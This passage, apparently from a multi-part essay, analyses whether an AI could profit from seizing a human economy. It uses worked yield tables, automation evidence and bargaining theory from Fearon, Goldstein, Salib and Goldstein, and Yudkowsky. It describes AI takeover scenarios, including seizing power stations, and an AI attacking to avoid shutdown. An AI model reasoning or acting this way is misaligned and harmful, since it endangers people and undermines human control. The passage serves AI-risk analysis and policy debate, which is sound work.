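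An AI has a use for only half of this capacity. Missing inputs reduce that half's output by 30 percent, to 35. The AI spends 0.3 units on robots, computers and repairs for every unit of capacity it uses, or 15 in all, so its yield is 20. If it has a use for 80 percent of the capacity, the same calculation gives a yield of 32.

| | Human occupier | AI that can use half | AI that can use 80 percent |
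|---|---|---|---|
| Usable capacity | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Output after losses | 80 | 35 | 56 |
| Workers' keep | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| Yield | 30 | 20 | 32 |

The AI keeps 0.4 units for each unit of capacity it uses, so it needs a use for 75 percent of the economy to match the human occupier's 30. This threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions. It would fall to 50 percent if missing inputs reduced output by only 10 percent instead of 30, or if those losses stayed at 30 percent but the machines cost 0.1 instead of 0.3.

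Cheaper machines are plausible. Part 1 assumes that one $30,000 robot, working around the clock, replaces four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each. The robot's body costs about a tenth of what those four workers cost in a year, although the 0.3 also has to cover computing, electricity and repairs.

Guarding its assets, however, would lower the AI's yield. If it had to spend 5 units on protection, as much as the human occupier spends on control, its yield would be 15 in one case and 27 in the other, both lower than the occupier's.

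The human occupier's largest expense is the 45 units that workers live on. However cruel he is, he has an economic reason to keep them fit enough to work, which an AI that needed no workers would lack. In the first AI case, the half of the economy that the AI cannot use might support many of the people, but only if they could still get fuel, electricity and other supplies that the AI might want.

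### An AI that still needs some workers

An AI might plan production and do the office work long before robots could do everything else. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a phase in which AI directs human labor, probably before factories are fully automated, because directing people requires better software but not better robots. The AI would advise each worker in real time, track what everyone was doing and adjust the plan. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and carry out the AI's instructions.

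AI surveillance would strengthen Liberman's argument that modern technology helps an occupier control a population. Human police can record everyone but cannot watch all the recordings, which an AI could do at little cost. An AI would also make it harder for workers at an occupied engineering company to shirk unnoticed, because it would do the thinking and leave them with physical tasks that, like coal mining, a camera can check.

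If cheap monitoring cuts the human occupier's control costs from 5 units to 1, while output stays at 80 and the workers' upkeep at 45, the yield rises from 30 to 34. If monitoring also makes people work harder and output rises to 90, the yield is 44. The smaller increase fits the evidence from the 1940s better, because output fell mainly for lack of raw materials such as coal, which monitoring would not have supplied.

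Needing fewer workers could also make each of them more powerful. In the earlier example, one absentee among the 1,000 steelworkers made almost no difference. If the AI needs only ten people, each can see that his absence matters, and a group that small can easily agree to strike. Their power would depend on how quickly the AI could replace them, and they would have very little if it could talk any healthy adult through the job by earpiece.

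Lee doubts that people would put up with such an arrangement. His objection resembles the quagmire view, and the reply is again that people may hate an occupier and still work for food. But an AI that needed workers at scattered sites would have to secure every site. Lee's example is a mine in Chile, where someone has to be present to do whatever the robots cannot. If the mine lies outside the captured territory, watching the occupied population more closely does not help.

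### How close is automation to this?

Some factories already run for long periods with nobody inside. Companies call them "dark" or "lights-out" factories because machines do not need lighting. Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023) reports that FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has run production this way since 2001, and that a Philips plant in the Netherlands makes electric razors with 128 robots and nine quality inspectors.

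Lights-out factories still depend on people. According to Siemens' *Lights-out factory*, the method is easiest for simple mass production of a standard product on a fixed schedule, and people supervise remotely and respond to alerts. EY's *Why autonomous manufacturing matters* describes production lines that run unattended for a specified time, while people handle exceptions. Advanced Technology Services, a maintenance company, explains that lines usually run unattended on nights and weekends, and that the machines still require maintenance. All three firms sell services to manufacturers and have reason to make automation sound advanced, so they are credible when they admit it still needs people.

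An occupier would face unusually many disruptions to routine production. A dark factory can make razors all night because the right plastic arrives on time and engineers have spent months removing faults. A captured factory might have damaged machines and unfamiliar substitute materials, and would need unplanned repairs.

General-purpose robots might handle such work, and they are becoming cheap enough to be practical. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. It calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labor costing $30 an hour.

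That calculation leaves out repairs. Lee considers a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has failed. In a week of continuous work it would save about $5,000. If each repair cost more than that, the robot would not pay for itself at any purchase price. He also thinks today's robots lack the touch and precision of human hands. Cotra agrees that humanoid robots are not very useful yet, but suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do.

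Recent progress in software lends some support to Cotra's optimism. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Fable 5.2 model. But the index covers remote work, not physical tasks such as replacing a pump or finding a leak, so it is weak evidence about the physical upkeep of captured assets.

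The number of robots is another constraint. Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoids a year. Part 2 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5 to 15 million a year is plausible by 2030 if demand grows very aggressively. To reach 5 million a year in four years, production would have to double about every five months. Epoch AI found that production of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, reaching 5 million a year would take roughly 7 to 12 years.

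Lee expects specialized machines to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. This could raise output per worker enormously, but plants would still need workers. A power station that went from 500 employees to five would still stop when something broke that only those five could fix.

In a January 2026 post, Cotra considered what AI systems would need to do to survive and keep multiplying if every human died. They would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, make chips and adapt to shortages, and she wrote that they clearly could not do this yet. In the debate with Lee, she guessed that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. A conqueror that could still get some supplies from human companies would not need to automate all of this work, so it could do without human labor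 in a captured territory before it became fully self-sufficient.

The first AI to run an industry without people might do so very badly. Planned Obsolescence calls this stage *adequacy*, meaning that removing all the people no longer reduces output to zero. At *supremacy*, a much later stage, removing them would increase output, because their work would no longer justify feeding and managing them. Suppose an AI could use 80 percent of the captured economy in the worked example but get only a tenth of normal output from it without people. It would produce 8 units and spend 24 on machines. Such a conqueror would lose money by dismissing its workers, and would have the usual reasons to keep them fed and supervised.

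Cotra thinks complete AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He expects that AI will be able to run a society by directing human workers at least a decade before robots can cost-effectively do everything people can.

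## When would seizing still be worse than trading or buying?

In the invented comparison, an AI got 20 or 32 units a year out of a captured economy. Both yields are positive, but the AI, like a human government, might still have done better by buying what it wanted.

### Buying the factory

Brooks argued in 1999 that a rich state seldom needs to conquer another one to control its industry, because its companies can buy or build factories there. Foreign direct investment had become much easier, growing worldwide from about $60 billion a year in 1985 to an estimated $315 billion in 1995. It also spares a state the cost of a war, the burden of administering foreign territory, diplomatic isolation and military reprisals. The historians Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher had similarly argued in 1953 that nineteenth-century Britain had less need to rule a territory directly if its merchants and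 investors could already operate there.

Brooks's example is Canada. He wrote that the United States could conquer it very easily, but that American companies already owned or controlled much of what was worth having there. By 1989 a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American ones. He concluded that the United States had zero willingness to conquer Canada.

Canada is weak evidence for the argument, because the United States last invaded it during the War of 1812, long before American companies owned much there. Ownership also did not end all American interest in annexation. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, said he would use "economic force", but not military force, to make Canada part of the United States.

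Brooks's list of the costs that investment avoids also omits the price of the investment. Suppose a factory earns 10 units a year and the interest rate is 10 percent. A buyer pays 100 for the factory, which is what it is worth, so he gains control but is no richer. A conqueror pays the owner nothing, and if he can get only 6 a year from the factory, it is still worth 60 to him. If the factory's share of the cost of the war is 40, he gains 20, and buying is better only if that share is more than 60. Investment is therefore a good substitute for conquest if a government wants access to an industry, but a poor one if it wants to get rich at the owners' expense.

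Owners also need to trust the host government. Suppose the buyer has paid his 100 and then learns there is a 5 percent chance each year that the host will confiscate the factory. It is now worth only about 67, and his own government could restore the other 33 by removing the danger. Brooks accepts that threats to foreign holdings have often tempted states to conquer, but replies that companies now spread their factories and suppliers over so many countries that losing those in one country matters less. As with captured plants, this is less reassuring where there is only one supplier.

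A host government can also let the owner keep the company but ban its exports. The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, involved both kinds of interference. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions away from the owner. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips. European customers could not get those chips, and carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. Both governments relaxed their measures that November.

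Conquest would end a host's export ban, but it might lead other countries to impose an embargo, as Iraq found in Kuwait.

### What other states might do

Liberman grants that opposition from other states usually makes conquest a net loss, so a government planning an attack has to estimate how likely those states are to intervene. In the first section's example, a quick war and four years of occupation left a profit of 32. If intervention would add 100 to the cost, the attacker breaks even when the chance of intervention is 32 percent. At 20 percent it can expect to gain 12, and at 50 percent to lose 18.

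Two governments could agree on what a conquest would yield and still make opposite decisions if they disagreed about how third countries would respond. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped that Britain would stay neutral if Russia appeared to be the aggressor, but Britain entered the war against Germany.

### Why rivals fight when both could gain from a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions.

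The threat of seizure may affect the price of a sale instead of causing a war. The United States bought Louisiana from France in 1803, and Fearon notes that talk in the US Senate of using force had apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell.

Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that they may misjudge each other's strength or determination. If both sides in the example put their own chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. A deal becomes impossible once each side rates its chances above 62.5 percent. Talking may not correct the error, because each side has reasons to bluff or hide what it can do. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, thought Japanese secrecy might be partly responsible.

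The other reason is that governments may not be able to trust each other's promises, especially when power is shifting. Suppose the disputed resources bring in 100 units a year, and a war would permanently cut this to 80, all of which would go to the winner. The two sides are evenly matched this year, but from next year the rising side would have a 90 percent chance of winning.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 40 a year, or 440 over eleven years. If it waits, the rising side will accept no less than the 72 a year it could then expect from a war, which leaves the declining side at most 28 a year for the remaining ten years. Even if the rising side gives up the whole 100 this year, the declining side gets no more than 380 in total, so it does better to attack, although an equal split every year would have given each side 550. The rising side would promise that split today, but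 nothing would make it keep the promise next year.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build an AI far more capable than people. It argues that both problems, especially distrust of promises, create a significant risk that one state will attack before its rival succeeds. Such an attack could make sense to the attacker even if the captured data centers yielded nothing.

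### Would an AI and humanity reach a deal?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to AIs with their own aims. He assumes that their goals conflict with people's, that they reason strategically and that they are roughly as powerful as humanity. War would then be costly for both sides, but he still thinks there is a significant chance of it because he expects both of Fearon's problems to be unusually severe.

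Nobody can easily convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between AIs and people to learn from. Biological weapons might have no effect on machines. Goldstein also expects many people to think of AIs as tools that will always be docile, and so to assume humanity is certain to win. In the example, people certain of victory would expect 80 from a war, while an AI that thought the odds were even would expect 40. Those expectations add up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

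Power would also be shifting in the AI's favor, because AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they might eventually improve themselves. Some bargains would also shift power, by weakening an AI that accepts an off-switch or strengthening one that wins the right to improve itself. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often avoid war if power shifts gradually, and he proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities.

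Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes stop at a coastline, or spare each other's civilians because each side has civilians to lose. AIs might have no civilians or cities, and their data centers might be inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. But the prospect of total war should also make a settlement more attractive, so this concern is a better reason to think a war would be terrible than to think one is likely. If war destroyed 60 of the 100 units instead of 20, each side could expect only 20 from fighting and would have reason to accept much worse terms.

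Goldstein identifies ways bargaining could fail, but he does not estimate the probability of war. His arguments also apply only while the two sides are roughly equal. A reader of his online summary, also titled *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, objected that AI might be more like a natural disaster than a rival, and that "you can't negotiate with a hurricane." Goldstein accepts that bargaining theory has little to offer in such a case, and writes that it does not apply to people who step on anthills.

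### Contracts and property for AIs

A company can now legally delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this gives a capable AI a reason to strike first, which in turn gives people a reason to strike before it does. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. The two represent the situation with invented payoffs:

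| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking brings a side 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither attacked.

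A treaty would not solve the problem, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would remain to punish it. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

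They leave out interest, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But even an endless series of payments has a limited value today, so more trades are not always enough. If the two sides trade once a week, each gains 156 a year. At any interest rate above about 3 percent, that is worth less than 5,000 now, however long they go on trading. The rapidly growing AI in the previous section could earn 75 percent a year on its own industry, so it would need to gain about 3,750 a year from trade. It might do so, since an AI could make many contracts at once. But the faster its own industry grows, the more people have to offer to make trade worthwhile for it.

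The model also depends on an open-ended series of trades, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a note. Suppose both sides know that the AI will have no use for people in five years. The AI will then have nothing to lose by attacking. People can foresee this and have a reason to attack earlier, so the AI has a reason to attack earlier still.

Trade might fail to keep the peace even if both sides would be better off trading. In the model, an AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing the AI that people intended to trade.

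Some research on people links trade with peace. In a 1999 review, about twice as many studies associated trade with peace as with conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. None of this research involved a party that could win a war at almost no cost or do without the other's labor.

One of their own notes describes a less encouraging case. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the property of merchants it accused of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to give credit to Portuguese ones, who might be imprisoned before they could repay it. Portugal lost trade, but the Inquisition kept the property and used it to find more victims. Gains from trade protect people from seizure only if whoever might take their property would also lose those gains.

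Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued in online debates that AIs with unfamiliar goals would often do better by compromising with people than by fighting them. Barnett (2024) shared an early version of Salib and Goldstein's paper in a post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts. His case for compromise does not strictly require human labor to stay valuable. An AI might leave people their property because it would lose more by fighting for it than it would gain. But that would have to remain true however powerful the AI became.

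### If people have little to offer

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would fail if AIs no longer had any use for human work. People could still sell land and other resources, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted.

They think human work could keep its value for a long time, depending on what the AI is short of. If chips are scarce, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers, because robots would need chips and people do not. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it, so its best course might be to seize the power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark."

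The second case seems a serious possibility, because energy output grows much more slowly than machinery output in the previous section's growth model. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might invent fusion reactors and end the shortage. But the AI would still have a reason to take the existing power stations until the reactors were running.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects the idea that gains from trade would protect people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he argues that trade theory compares trading with not trading, so it does not show that a much stronger party would gain more by trading with a weaker one than by killing it and taking what it has. He and Nate Soares also argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that advanced AI would not need people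 as trading partners.

Suppose people's work is worth 5 units a year to an AI after it has paid them, and the land and energy they use would be worth 8 a year to it. The AI would gain 3 a year by getting rid of them. At 10 percent interest, that gain is worth 30 today, so the AI should attack if a war would cost it less than 30 and keep trading if it would cost more. People's work is worth the same to the AI in both cases, and only the cost of the war differs.

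Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent AI to win easily. Salib and Goldstein agree that if an AI were that powerful, "we are dead either way," whatever rights it has. But they expect less powerful AIs to come first, and think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore both what it would lose by fighting and what it would gain by trading. The table compares the premises of the three arguments.

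| | Goldstein | Salib and Goldstein | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative power | Roughly equal, but shifting toward AI | Neither side can win cheaply | AI far stronger |
| Human labor | Trade would help, but the argument does not depend on it | Must stay valuable to AIs | Worth less than the resources people use |
| Cost of war to the AI | High | High | Very low |
| Promises | Hard to trust while AI is improving | Courts can enforce small contracts, but not a peace treaty | Nobody could enforce them |
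| Expected result | A significant chance of war | Trade, if AIs have legal rights | Seizure |

The argument for trade depends on a balance of power that may not last. An AI with property could spend its profits on computing power until it no longer had to fear a war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would let them keep property only if they didn't use it to become more dangerous. But Goldstein's other paper treats self-improvement as one of the hardest things to bargain over, because even a limited right to it shifts power. The threat of losing its property also deters an AI only while people are strong enough to take it away.

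Trade is better for an AI if people supply something it cannot soon replace, a war would probably destroy much of what it wants, and it expects people to keep future bargains. Seizure is better if the AI can win quickly and with few losses, wants the land or energy that people need to live, and will soon have no use for their work. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might make seizure less attractive by building a system that would destroy valuable resources after a successful takeover. Like the proposal that Taiwan should threaten to wreck its chip plants, this would work only against an attacker that wanted those resources for itself.

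An AI's goals may have little to do with economic gain. One that mainly aimed to avoid being shut down might attack even if it expected to get nothing from the captured economy. Offering it goods would not remove its reason to attack, but a believable promise not to shut it down might. Another AI might need only a few data centers to achieve its goal, so it would gain little from taking over a country even if it could do so easily.
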